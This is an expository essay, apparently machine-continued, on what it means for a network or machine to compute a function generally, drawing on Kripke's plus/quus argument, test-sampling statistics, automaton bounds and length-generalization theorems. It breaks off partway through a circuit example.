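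Suppose the one-column adder works in a shop whose sums never send a carry into a column whose digits add up to nine. It gets every sum in the shop right, so none of them could distinguish its rule from addition. On Harding and Sharadin's account, it has a deployment-specific ability to add. Outside the shop, the two rules give different answers for 147 + 255, and the adder gives the one-column answer. Its success in the shop is therefore poor evidence of a generic ability to add.

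*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability relative to a distribution of questions and a distribution of prompts. A model has the capability if its average performance clears a threshold and withstands small changes in wording. The adder's average clears an 80% threshold on random five-digit sums but not on ten-digit ones. The definition is easy to apply, but under it "the model can add" is incomplete until someone specifies the distributions and the threshold.

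### The distribution that shaped the mechanism

The training distribution, which determines how often each kind of example appears in training, helps to cause the mechanism, so retraining on a different one may produce a network with a different correctness set (the inputs it answers correctly). Changing the test distribution changes only the score of the same network. A hand-written adder has no training distribution, but it has a score on every test distribution.

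Long carries illustrate the difference. In random five-digit sums, a carry from the units passes through four columns that each add up to nine only about 45 times in a million, so a network trained on such sums would rarely see this case. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), which divides addition into smaller tasks, describes passing a carry through nines as the most complex of them. But small transformers can learn it. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) examines networks that work out a carry across a whole run of nines, as in 555555555 + 444444448. The one-column adder would give 999999903 instead of 1000000003.

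Adding more of these long carries to the training set might teach a network to handle them, while adding more to the test would only lower the score of a network that can't. If training and testing both use random digits, long carries will be rare in both, and the test will seldom detect a network's failure on them. A network that failed only when a carry had to run from the units through four columns that each sum to nine would still score 99.9955% on random five-digit sums.

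Hu and colleagues cut a square out of the addition table, which removed those sums from training and concentrated the test on them. Models trained on a random split correctly answered held-out sums from the same square, so the change in training caused the holes.

### What doesn't depend on the weights

The criterion doesn't need a test distribution. It requires all answers to be correct, so one wrong answer means failure, however little weight a test gives to that input. The one-column adder therefore has no general algorithm for adding whole numbers, even if the shop's customers are satisfied with it.

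Some comparisons between mechanisms don't depend on a test distribution. Suppose an engineer improves the adder so that it checks two columns to the right for a carry instead of one. It now makes a mistake only when a carry has to pass through two consecutive columns whose digits each add up to nine. It is right on all the sums the old version got right and on others too, so it can't score lower on any test. The test affects only how much the score improves. On random five-digit sums, the new version scores 98.65%.

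A pocket calculator that adds numbers of up to eight digits correctly and shows an error for anything longer scores 100% on random five-digit sums, while the original adder scores 82.6%. On random twenty-digit sums, the adder scores 40.0% and the calculator almost 0%. Each gets some sums right that the other gets wrong, so which one covers more of addition depends on how much each kind of sum matters to the user. For someone adding household bills, the calculator is the better choice.

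A percentage for partial coverage therefore depends on both the mechanism and the test distribution, so an evaluator who reports one should also report the distribution. Separate results for different kinds of input help too. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) groups test items with similar conditions into "capability slices" and treats a capability as a stable pattern across them, not as a property of a named benchmark. The adder's inputs fall into two natural slices. It is always wrong when a carry enters a column of nine and always right otherwise, so its score on any test is the share of items without such a carry.

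Dividing the test inputs into slices removes the dependence on how inputs are weighted only if the mechanism behaves uniformly within each slice. If an evaluator groups together all five-digit sums with at least one column whose digits add up to nine, the adder gets 57.5% of them right when the digits are random, but none when every item resembles 99999 + 1.

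## Which function the mechanism is judged against

Unlike the score, the correctness set doesn't depend on how an evaluator draws the inputs. It does depend on the target function, which the training data don't determine. A network trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113 has 8,939 untrained pairs, each of which could have any of 113 answers. About 10^18,352 functions therefore fit the training set, and addition is only one of them. Anyone who says the network is right on untrained pairs has to specify which of these functions defines the right answers.

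### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke made this problem famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He offers it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke", a phrase that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57, and now adds 68 and 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant another function, *quus*:

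- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. If she meant quus, then to be consistent she should have answered 5 for 68 + 57. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125, but asks what fact about her makes addition the function she meant. Most people have added numbers above 57, but *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012) points out that everyone has some limit they have never passed, and the sceptic can use that number instead.

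In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models, with the training data in place of the woman's past answers. They report that models add almost perfectly at the trained lengths but their accuracy drops sharply on longer sums, and they take the plus/quus problem to predict this. But the sceptic's argument doesn't predict errors, since it applies just as well to a network that adds correctly at every length anyone tries.

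If a network is trained on all sums of numbers below 57, its training data fit both addition and this quus. Its weights are fixed after training, so we can run it on 68 + 57. An output of 125 rules out this quus, and an output of 5 rules out addition. He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, trained small networks with a separate memory to add binary numbers. After training on inputs of up to ten symbols, the networks had learned what He and Wu call a quus, which matched addition on the training sums but differed from it on longer ones. When the training inputs went up to twenty symbols, the difference almost disappeared, and the networks correctly added at least 99.2% of pairs of hundred-bit numbers.

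Running a mechanism shows what it computes only on inputs it can take. Suppose the longest sum that fits into a model's input has 100,000 digits in each number. A function that equals addition up to that length and returns 5 beyond it agrees with addition on every sum the model can receive. Testing the model therefore can't distinguish the two functions, even if we know every sum it answers correctly.

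For addition modulo 113 this difficulty disappears, because the domain has only 12,769 pairs and all of them fit. It also disappears for ordinary addition if the claim of generality stops at 100,000 digits, because addition and the longer quus are the same function on that domain. Only someone who claims that the model can add whole numbers of any length has to explain why its outputs count as addition rather than the longer quus.

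### Finite dispositions and faulty machines

An obvious reply to the sceptic is that the woman meant addition because, even before anyone asked, she was disposed to answer 125. A *disposition* is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, as a fragile glass tends to break when struck. The criterion consists of strong conditionals about dispositions in this sense.

Kripke has two arguments against this reply. Guardo (2012), in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, restates them as objections to the simple rule that the right answer is the one the person was disposed to give. The first, the argument from finitude, is that some numbers are too large for anyone to take in. A person asked to add them might only shrug, and the rule would make the shrug the right answer. The second is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone would have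 answered 5 to 68 + 57 out of confusion, the rule makes 5 correct, so it leaves no room for the idea of a mistake.

In a lecture in Austria in 1984, Kripke applied the same arguments to machines. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes the lecture from a transcript. Kripke's main target was the computational functionalism that Putnam attacked with his rock argument. If multiplying in one's head is running a certain program, something has to make it a program for multiplication. Burgess illustrates the difficulty with "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous N and zero otherwise. He suggests that N be a power of 10 greater than the number of particles in the visible universe. It would have to be much greater, since encryption software already multiplies numbers hundreds of digits long, but N can be as large as the argument needs.

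The argument from finitude is weaker for addition than for multiplication. According to Burgess, Kripke spent much of the lecture explaining that a machine with a fixed amount of storage can add but can't multiply. A machine that adds two numbers column by column from the right only has to remember whether it is carrying a 1. Its whole procedure is a table of 200 cases, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry, and the table works for numbers of any length. To switch to another rule after 100 columns, whatever the digits, the machine would have to count the columns, which takes at least 101 internal states instead of two. So an engineer who finds only two states can rule out every quus of that kind, provided the machine keeps working and something outside it keeps supplying digits.

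No real machine keeps working for ever, and Burgess thinks Kripke's most important point is about breakdowns. Unlike "this machine is hot", which describes a physical condition, "this machine is malfunctioning" means that the machine isn't doing what it is supposed to do. The statement is therefore incomplete until someone says which program the machine is supposed to run. Buechner (2011) describes the resulting circle in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*. We have to set breakdowns aside to find out which function a machine computes, but we have to know the function to tell a breakdown from normal operation.

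An adding machine that has lost a tooth from a gear might give 302 for 147 + 255. A toymaker could build an exact copy, missing tooth included, to puzzle children. Although the two machines are physically alike, printing 302 is a malfunction only in the worn adder, because the toy was built to do it.

Part of this problem has a practical solution for a trained network. If a chip fault changes an output from 17 to 18, engineers can find the discrepancy by recomputing the output from the stored weights. The mechanism M, as defined here, is the weights and code, which don't wear out. But if the weights themselves produce 18, engineers have no other weights to compare them with, so calling 18 an error requires a target function.

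### Ideal conditions

A defender of dispositions can appeal to how the person or machine would answer in ideal conditions, with unlimited memory and no faults. This is circular if "ideal conditions" just means conditions in which the answers are right. Kripke thought a little experimentation would show that nobody can define them any other way. Guardo objects that Kripke never proves this, but also rejects the proposal, arguing that the idealised dispositions don't exist. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* argues that the standard account of computing a function avoids the circularity.

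For memory, at least, the circularity can be avoided in some machines. "The same program with more memory" can be described without mentioning addition, and an engineer can give an ordinary program more memory. He and Wu did this with networks trained to reverse strings of at most five symbols. With a larger memory and no further training, the networks reversed strings of a million symbols without error.

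He and Wu also prove when such an extension can have only one result. If a learner's decisions depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs get longer, such as a position or a count, some other learner matches it on every training input but answers differently on some longer ones. If its decisions depend only on a fixed set of symbols and states, and on whether two things are the same, it meets only finitely many situations. Each task then has a size such that any learner of this kind that is right on all inputs up to that size is right on every input its memory can hold. They conclude, against Kripke's sceptic, that a finite disposition can determine that the function is plus rather than quus, even for numbers nobody has met.

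The proof requires a clear separation between rule and memory, which many networks lack. GPT-2, for example, learned a separate vector for each of its 1,024 input positions and has none for position 1,025. To extend it to that position, someone would have to choose a vector, and different choices could give different functions.

Defining "no faults" without assuming a function is harder. A list of physical faults could include missing teeth, but then the toy would count as faulty too. *Computational Implementation* (2016) suggests another approach, in which a physical system implements a model if it reliably moves between states as the model's instructions require. Rare stray outputs then don't count, because they aren't reliable. But the one-column adder reliably gives 302 for 147 + 255, and would still do so with perfect gears and endless paper, so the idealisation shows that it computes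 the one-column rule.

That is a good way to say which function a mechanism computes, but it can't supply the target function. If the target were whatever M computes in ideal conditions, the one-column adder would make no errors, just as the pupil with the subtraction bug made none when judged by the buggy rule.

A more recent objection to dispositions would apply even if they covered every sum. It starts from a footnote in which Kripke says that his argument doesn't really depend on the sum being new. Take a "dated sum" that equals x + y until the end of 2030 and 5 from then on. Every answer anyone has given to 68 + 57 fits both this function and addition. A disposition to answer 125 to "68 + 57" doesn't specify a date, so it doesn't distinguish between them. We could instead say that a person is now disposed to answer 125 on 1 January 2031. But then the disposition has to refer to a particular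 day, and the sceptic can ask what makes it refer to that day rather than another.

This dilemma is less of a problem for machines than for speakers. A network with fixed weights and no clock gives the same output for 68 + 57 on every date. A program with a clock can switch its answers at midnight without referring to anything, just as a timer turns off an oven. An engineer can check M for a clock, but finding none shows only that M doesn't compute the dated sum. If the dated sum were the target, M's answer of 125 in 2031 would be wrong.

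### The maker's intention

Dictionaries define a thing's function as either what it does or what it is for, and Burgess traces much of the confusion about functionalism to these two senses. A natural heart pumps blood, while an artificial heart is also for pumping blood, because its designer intended it to. The target function is a function in the sense of purpose, so the maker's intention is a reasonable place to look for it. That intention explains the difference between the worn adder and the toy, and people ordinarily use it to decide whether a calculator has gone wrong.

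Kripke allows this for designed machines but not for brains, or for a machine that "just fell from the sky". Trained networks are somewhere in between. The people who trained a small transformer on a table of sums meant it to add. The developers of a language model trained on a large part of the internet may not have specifically planned for nine-digit addition, and they certainly didn't plan for most of the tasks people now test it on.

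Users can specify the intended function in the prompt. Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked them to write out every step. The accuracy of one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 90% on five-digit sums to 39% on 35-digit sums. At five digits, only 24 of its 90 correct sums came with a correct record of the steps. The prompt fixed the target function but didn't make the model carry out the procedure.

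Appealing to intentions also doesn't answer Kripke's original sceptic, who can ask what makes the trainer's intention an intention to teach addition rather than quus. And the relevant intentions can change when the mechanism gets a new user. A shopkeeper who buys the toy to add up bills can fairly complain that it gets 147 + 255 wrong, whatever the toymaker intended.

### Simple functions and natural functions

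Perhaps a mechanism should be judged against the function that gives the shortest description of it. Suppose a network is right on all but ten of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, and the ten errors have no pattern. Listing its outputs takes about 87,000 bits. "Addition modulo 113, except for these ten pairs" takes a short formula plus about 20 bits for each exception, or roughly 200 bits. On this view, addition is the target and the ten exceptions are errors, whether or not anyone decided beforehand that the network was supposed to add.

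Kripke had considered a similar reply. Burgess reports him as remarking that nobody had worked out the right measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting, so the sceptic could raise the same doubt about the measure. Mathematicians have since developed the idea of description length, but it still depends on the choice of language. Quus needs an extra clause about 57 in a language with a symbol for plus, while addition needs the extra clause in a language that has a symbol for quus instead. Changing the language alters all lengths by at most a fixed amount, which is negligible beside 87,000 bits but can easily exceed the difference of a few characters between plus and quus.

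Systematic errors are a worse problem for this proposal. The one-column adder is wrong on 17.4% of random five-digit sums, and listing these as exceptions to addition would take far more space than stating the rule it actually follows. The shortest description therefore makes the one-column rule the target, so the adder's wrong sums again don't count as errors.

The philosopher David Lewis and his followers appeal to nature instead of human standards of simplicity. They hold that some distinctions exist in the world whether or not anyone draws them, and that a word or practice that roughly matches one of these distinctions becomes attached to it. Burgess compares this to a jeweller's light tap splitting a crystal along a plane that was already there. On this view, if addition is more natural than quus, the woman meant addition, and her slips don't count against that. Burgess says he can only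 respond with an incredulous stare.

*Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) gives one mathematical formulation of the idea that some ways of extending a pattern are better than others. It starts from quus and studies symmetries in functions on lists. For example, reversing a list gives the same result whether all the 3s are deleted before or after the reversal. A quus-like function that reverses lists of fewer than 57 items and otherwise returns an empty list lacks this symmetry. Given 60 items, ten of them 3s, it returns the other 50 in reverse if the 3s are deleted first, but an empty list if they are deleted afterwards. The symmetry is an objective difference between the two functions that doesn't depend on the language used to describe them.

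Even so, the more symmetrical or natural function isn't always the one people want. Image-editing programs often store brightness as a number from 0 to 255. When they add 200 and 100, they return 255, because nothing can be brighter than white. This function equals addition for small numbers and gives a constant beyond a limit, as quus does. A network trained to brighten pictures should compute this function, so it would be wrong to judge the network against ordinary addition because addition is more natural.

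### Who may name the function

In the solution that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, an answer is correct because it survives correction by a community. Barman and colleagues point out that this treats people and models differently. A speaker belongs to a practice in which others keep correcting her, while a model's test answers are compared with a fixed list that people approved earlier. Barman and colleagues add that the practice determines which answers are right but does not explain what ability produces them.

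For the criterion, it is enough that the practice of arithmetic fixes 125 as the correct answer to 68 + 57 and that the weights determine whether M outputs it. The sceptic may still ask what makes people mean addition by "addition", but he can ask that about every word, including "quus", so the question isn't a special difficulty for claims about networks.

"M has a general algorithm" is short for "M has a general algorithm for f", and coverage is always measured against a named function. Anyone may name the function, whether the developer, a buyer or a critic. It must have a value for every input in the domain, and its definition must not refer to M's outputs. If someone picks the function after seeing those outputs, high coverage is no longer evidence that M learned what anyone set out to teach it.

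People who judge the mechanism against different functions don't contradict each other. The toymaker can truthfully advertise full coverage of the one-column rule while the shopkeeper reports 82.6% on random five-digit sums. They would disagree only if the toymaker claimed that it adds any two numbers.

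## What finite tests can show about all inputs

Once someone has named the target function, an evaluator can run a mechanism M and compare its answers with the right ones. For addition of whole numbers, no finite set of tests can establish by itself that M is correct on every input. For any finite test that M passes, a table that stores only the tested sums and outputs 0 for everything else also passes, but the table is wrong on almost every other sum.

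An evaluator can test every input in a small finite domain, as researchers do with the 12,769 sums modulo 113. On a larger domain, the evaluator needs a further assumption, and what the tests show depends on that assumption.

### Random samples and the rule of three

Suppose an evaluator draws n inputs independently from a test distribution and M gets them all right. If M's error rate on that distribution is p, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when:

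(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) calls it simple and very accurate for large n. For 3,000 tests, the rule gives 0.1%, and the exact figure is 0.0998%.

The evaluator can then claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%, because a mechanism with a higher error rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* applies the same reasoning to trials in which no patient has a bad reaction, and allows for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so 3,000 tests without an error put the error rate below about 0.15%.

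The limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the tests, and a network can satisfy it and still have a systematic fault. The hypothetical network fails only when a carry from the units column passes through four columns that each add up to nine, which happens in 45 of every million random five-digit sums. It would pass a test of 3,000 such random sums 87% of the time. An evaluator would need to test about 67,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

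Sampling provides particularly weak evidence for a claim about every input. Suppose a network trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113 is wrong on one of the 8,939 untrained pairs. A random test of 3,000 of those pairs would miss the error about two times in three. The evaluator would have to test 95% of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

### Rules of a known form

If the evaluator knows what kind of rule M follows, a few tests can determine M's answers on all inputs. A polynomial of degree d is a sum of powers of x up to x^d, each multiplied by a constant. If M computes some polynomial of degree at most d, its values at any d + 1 different points determine all the others. If two such polynomials agree at d + 1 points, their difference is zero at those points. The difference also has degree at most d, and a polynomial of degree at most d that is zero at more than d points is zero everywhere,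 so the two polynomials are the same.

For example, suppose M returns 0, 1 and 4 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2. If M computes a polynomial of degree at most 2, that polynomial is x². If the degree could be 3, M might instead compute x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2), which gives the same three answers but returns 15 for 3. The three tests can't rule out this alternative, but the assumption that the degree is at most 2 does.

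The bound on the degree must also be low enough to rule out some functions. In arithmetic modulo 113, every function of a single input from 0 to 112 is a polynomial of degree at most 112. Assuming only that M computes such a polynomial therefore rules out nothing, and the theorem requires testing all 113 inputs.

For machines that read inputs of any length, the number of internal states can play the same role as the degree. A *deterministic finite automaton* reads a string one symbol at a time. Its current state and the next symbol determine its next state, and it answers yes if it finishes in a state marked accepting. If two automata with m and n states agree on every string of length up to m + n − 2, they agree on all strings.

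Two automata read strings of the letter a. Automaton A has two states and accepts strings of even length. Automaton B has three states and accepts strings whose length leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 3.

| Length of string | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Automaton B | yes | no | yes | yes |

They first differ at length 3, which is 2 + 3 − 2, so testing only up to length 2 would have missed the difference.

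The bound follows from a procedure for sorting states, which lecture notes from the University of Washington set out for a single automaton. For a comparison of two, we can put all m + n states into one collection:

1. Put the accepting states in one group and the rest in another. States in the same group agree on the empty string.
2. Split a group if the same symbol takes two of its members into different groups. Members that stay together agree on all strings up to one symbol longer than before.
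3. Repeat until a round makes no split. Later rounds can't make one either, because they would start from the same groups.

The sorting starts with two groups and can end with at most m + n, so at most m + n − 2 rounds split a group. If the two starting states are still together after that, no string separates them. (If all the states are accepting, or none are, the automata agree on every string.) In the example, three rounds put each of the five states in its own group. Chen, Ma and Li (2025) prove the corresponding result for automata of equal size, with a bound of 2n − 2, in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*.

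An adding machine writes a digit at every step instead of giving one answer at the end, so its states start in a single group. This allows one more split and raises the bound to m + n − 1. The correct column-by-column adder has two states. The one-column adder also has two, because it stores only whether the previous column's digits added up to ten or more. Since the two machines compute different functions, their outputs must differ on some sum of at most three columns, such as 147 + 255.

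Suppose an evaluator knows that a machine processes columns of digits from right to left and has at most two states. If it gets the last three digits right for all one million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, it can add numbers of any length correctly. Without the limit on states, passing the same tests would prove nothing about four-digit sums. The number of tests needed rises steeply with the number of states allowed. If the machine may have ten states, the tests have to cover eleven columns, which means 10^22 pairs.

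### Programs too short to be tables

An evaluator who knows nothing about a program's states may still know its length. A lookup table needs another entry for each new answer, but a program that adds stays the same length however many sums are tested. So a program that gives more correct answers than a table of its length could hold is not a plain lookup table.

To find the shortest possible table, suppose that it lists every tested input with its output, making m entries in all, and that it may compress them. Entry i occurs n_i times, and its code is l_i bits long. The table's total length is then:

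L = the sum of n_i × l_i over all the different entries

The codes can't all be very short, because the program must be able to tell where each one ends. According to the Kraft–McMillan inequality, this requires the sum of 2^(−l_i) to be at most 1. The shortest table uses the whole allowance, so the sum is exactly 1. The standard method for minimising a total under such a constraint, Lagrange multipliers, then makes n_i proportional to 2^(−l_i). Since the n_i add up to m:

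- n_i = m × 2^(−l_i), so l_i = log₂(m/n_i)
- L_min = the sum of n_i × log₂(m/n_i)

Frequent entries get short codes. If every entry is different, each n_i is 1 and L_min is m × log₂ m.

Suppose a program of one million bits seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string of 0s and 1s. If the tested inputs and outputs are all different strings, a lookup table with m entries takes roughly m × log₂ m bits, which reaches one million when m is about 63,000. Half of these entries are inputs, so about 31,500 correct answers rule out a table.

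Finite tests don't show that a program computes the intended function. A program meant to add zeros to every bit string could do so for strings of up to a billion bits and leave longer ones unchanged, and tests on shorter strings would never reveal this. Finite tests also don't rule out a lookup table. To find the square of a number's last digit, a program can isolate that digit and look up its square among ten stored values. This program is far too short to list every whole number, but it uses a table and gives the right answer for all of them.

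The formula also assumes that the table stores its inputs. A table of sums modulo 113 doesn't have to, because an entry's position can indicate which pair it belongs to. The formula gives a minimum of about 287,000 bits for that table, but the sums alone, stored in order, take about 87,000. If entries are looked up by position, the formula should count only the outputs, which roughly doubles the number of answers required in the example with the zeros.

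The size argument does not help with the networks in the grokking experiments. Power and colleagues' network had about 400,000 weights, and the complete table for division modulo 97 fits into about 61,000 bits. Even at one bit per weight, the network could have stored the table six times over.

### Training lengths that guarantee every length

A similar question about training a network is how long the training inputs must be before the learner is sure to get all longer inputs right. Gold showed in 1967 that, for any class of hypotheses a computer can list, a learner that tries them in a fixed order will eventually reach the right one, but his result doesn't give the length at which this happens. Chen, Ma and Li look for a length that someone could compute in advance from the complexity of the target function.

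Their ideal learner receives the right yes-or-no answer for every string of up to N symbols, has unlimited computing power, and returns the simplest hypothesis that fits. Suppose the target's complexity is at most c, and N is large enough to distinguish any two different hypotheses within that limit. The learner's choice is at least as simple as the target and agrees with it on every string up to length N, so it must be the target. With a smaller N, at least two such hypotheses fit the same data, and no learner could determine which is right.

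For automata with n states, the sufficient length is the 2n − 2 derived above. Chen and colleagues also study C-RASP, a small programming language for counting symbols, whose programs correspond closely to what transformers can compute. Their simplest programs accept a string of 0s and 1s if:

a × (number of 1s) − b × (length) − d > 0

where a, b and d are whole numbers no larger than T in size. For this class, their proof gives a sufficient length of 3T². The rule "more than half the symbols are 1s" has a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0, so T is 2 and strings of up to 12 symbols are enough. There are 8,191 of these, including the empty string. For a restricted class of programs with two layers, the length grows as a power of T, with an exponent that depends on the number of counting conditions in the first layer.

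Without those restrictions, no such length can be computed. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove this by turning equations into programs:

1. A two-layer program can check multiplication just by counting. If a string has n copies of x followed by m blocks, each with one y and n copies of z, the number of z's is n × m.
2. By combining such checks, the program can accept a string only if its symbol counts solve a given equation in whole numbers. It therefore accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution.
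3. If a sufficient length were computable, one could run the program on every string up to that length. If it accepted none, it would have to be equivalent to a program that rejects everything, so the equation would have no solution.
4. This would decide whether any such equation has a solution, which Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do.

The result covers transformers that round their numbers to a fixed number of bits except inside attention. If they round inside attention too, a sufficient test length can be computed, but it grows exponentially with the size of the network. Yang and colleagues give the example of a one-layer transformer that stores numbers with p bits and accepts any string containing at least 2^p copies of the letter a. With 16 bits, it rejects every string of fewer than 65,536 symbols, so tests on those strings can't distinguish it from a network that rejects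 every string.

In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) obtain computable lengths under different assumptions. In their idealised transformers, position codes repeat after a fixed number of places, and any further effect of position depends only on distance and stops after a fixed distance. They show that a shorter string with nearly the same proportions of the relevant symbols can stand in for a long one. Two one-layer networks of this kind that nearly agree on all strings up to a certain length therefore nearly agree on all longer ones. That length can still be very large. It includes the term 2^(p/γ), where p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores. With 16 bits and a gap of 0.5, this term exceeds four billion.

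None of these theorems guarantees anything about ordinary training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their learner is computationally intractable in general, and gradient descent may not find the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The negative results do apply to ordinary training, because if the ideal learner can't identify the target from strings of a certain length, no practical learner is guaranteed to either. Yang and colleagues offer this as one reason transformers in experiments stay accurate at several times their training length but always fail eventually.

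The theorems of Chen and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues also assume that the learner sees every string up to the given length, which is infeasible for binary strings of length 100 because there are more than 10^30 of them. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) analyze both the number of training examples and their length for transformers with fixed precision. They find that training on longer strings can be exponentially more efficient than training on more strings.

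### Proofs of accuracy from the weights

A trained network's weights determine its answers, so one can try to prove something about those answers without running every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points. The task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average.

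Taking one network apart, they found that it pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average across the networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. They then wrote programs that use this account to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. Wherever the account leaves something unexplained, the program assumes the worst. One such program checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and uses them to bound the accuracy on all the others. Averaged over the 151 networks, some of the results were:

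| Method | Accuracy proved | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Rely on more of the account | 70.2% | 2 million |

The shorter proofs depend on understanding the network, and they guarantee lower accuracy because that understanding is incomplete. The weights contain small, noise-like irregularities that mostly have little effect in practice, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up to a wrong answer. One short proof guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003% when it used a less tailored bound on the irregularities. Gross and colleagues, whose networks had just one layer, regard the build-up of such errors as a central obstacle.

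A random sample of 3,000 inputs would nearly always support a claim of more than 99.5% accuracy for an average network of this kind, which is higher than the proven 95.31%. But the sample gives only 95% confidence, while the proof is certain. Neither shows that the network is correct on every input, and the average network is wrong on about 13,000.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use the method and treats it mainly as a way to judge explanations of networks. A more faithful explanation should allow a higher guaranteed accuracy, and a simpler one should allow a shorter proof. On this view, a proof from the weights is useful even when running every input would give a better figure, because the proof tests whether researchers understand how the network gets its answers.

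### Where the assumptions come from

Test answers alone can't establish a limit on machine M's degree, number of states or size. A machine that passes every test on sums of up to 100 columns might still be counting the columns and switch to another rule after the 100th. To establish a limit, someone has to examine the machine or know how it was built.

A claim that M is right on every input in an infinite domain therefore always needs a premise about M, such as a limit on its complexity. A circuit diagram shows how many states the circuit has, and a program's file shows how long the program is. A network's weights also limit its complexity, but for large networks this limit is usually too high to make the required number of tests feasible. A tighter limit has to come from an account of how the network works.

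Even on a finite domain, exhaustive testing relies on the assumption that M's mechanism will give the same answers next time.

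## Counterfactuals about internal states and further training

An explanation of how a network works claims that particular internal states do particular jobs, which implies what the network would output if one of those states were different. The criterion doesn't test these implications. A natural amendment would also require M's internal states to behave like the steps of an algorithm for f. How much this requirement rules out depends on how freely a researcher may match M's states to those steps.

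### A machine that records its inputs

Chalmers compares two machines that output 0 for every number they receive. The first simply outputs 0, while the second runs a long calculation to determine whether the number is prime before outputting 0. Their answers cannot distinguish them, but few people would say that the first machine tests for primes.

Suppose the first machine gets two extra parts, an *input memory* and a *dial*. The input memory goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, like a tape that lists them. The dial has many positions and stays wherever someone sets it. Chalmers proves that a system with these two parts implements every finite automaton with the same input-output behaviour, even if implementation requires strong conditionals. The machine that always outputs 0 would then implement the prime tester too.

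A smaller example shows how the proof works. An automaton reads 0s and 1s and always outputs 0. Its two states, "even" and "odd", track whether it has read an even or odd number of 1s. Another machine also always outputs 0, but only records its inputs on a tape.

1. Match the blank tape with "even", the state in which the automaton starts.
2. Match every other tape with the state the automaton would reach after those inputs. The tape 1, 0 goes with "odd", and 1, 1 goes with "even".
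3. If the tape reads 1, 0 and another 1 arrives, it becomes 1, 0, 1, which goes with "even". The automaton also moves from "odd" to "even".

The third step works for every tape and every next input, including those that never occur, so the machine satisfies all the strong conditionals. But it never counts anything. Whoever drew up the matching did the counting in step 2. (The dial is needed only for automata with states that no inputs lead to from the start. Each new position of the dial supplies a fresh set of tapes to match with them.)

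Unlike the rock, the tape responds reliably to every input, so strong conditionals alone can't exclude it. Chalmers calls the result, which would mean, for example, that two people who behave alike implement the same automata if each carries a video camera and a dial, counterintuitive. He thinks the result may also apply to Block's conversation machine, although a finite list of conversations eventually runs out.

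### States with independent parts

To remedy this, Chalmers requires more structure inside each state. A state in a *combinatorial state automaton* has several parts, each with its own value, rather than a single label such as "even" or "odd". The rules specify how each part's next value depends on the input and the current values of the parts. A physical system implements the automaton only if each part corresponds to a separate region of the system and the rules hold for every combination of values, including those that don't arise in normal operation.

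The simple tape fails this requirement. Suppose an automaton has two parts, and the first becomes 1 if the parts currently differ and 0 if they are equal. Someone tries to imitate it with two regions, each with its own tape of inputs. If an experimenter replaces only the second tape with one that stands for the opposite value, the first part's next value should change. But the first tape grows just as it would have without the replacement, so it still stands for the value the first part would have taken then.

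An imitation could get round this if every region copied the records of all the others at every step. With three regions, the records would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times as long after 100 steps. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could work this way. He admits that such a system is logically possible, and that his definition needs another condition to exclude it. He suggests one possible condition, that a single uniform mechanism should lie behind each rule, but leaves the details open.

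He also worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves the same variable from place to place as space becomes free. Neural networks raise the same difficulty, because one unit often helps represent several pieces of information at once.

### Causal abstraction in a small circuit

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) replaces the separate regions with a more flexible kind of matching. In its example, taken from psychology, a child or an animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs stand in the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and no otherwise.

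A simple circuit can do this with seven variables, each of which is 0 or 1:

- A1 and A2 describe the objects in the first pair, and A3 and A4 those in the second.
- B1 is 1 if A1 = A2, and otherwise 0.
- B2 is 1 if A3 = A4, and otherwise 0.
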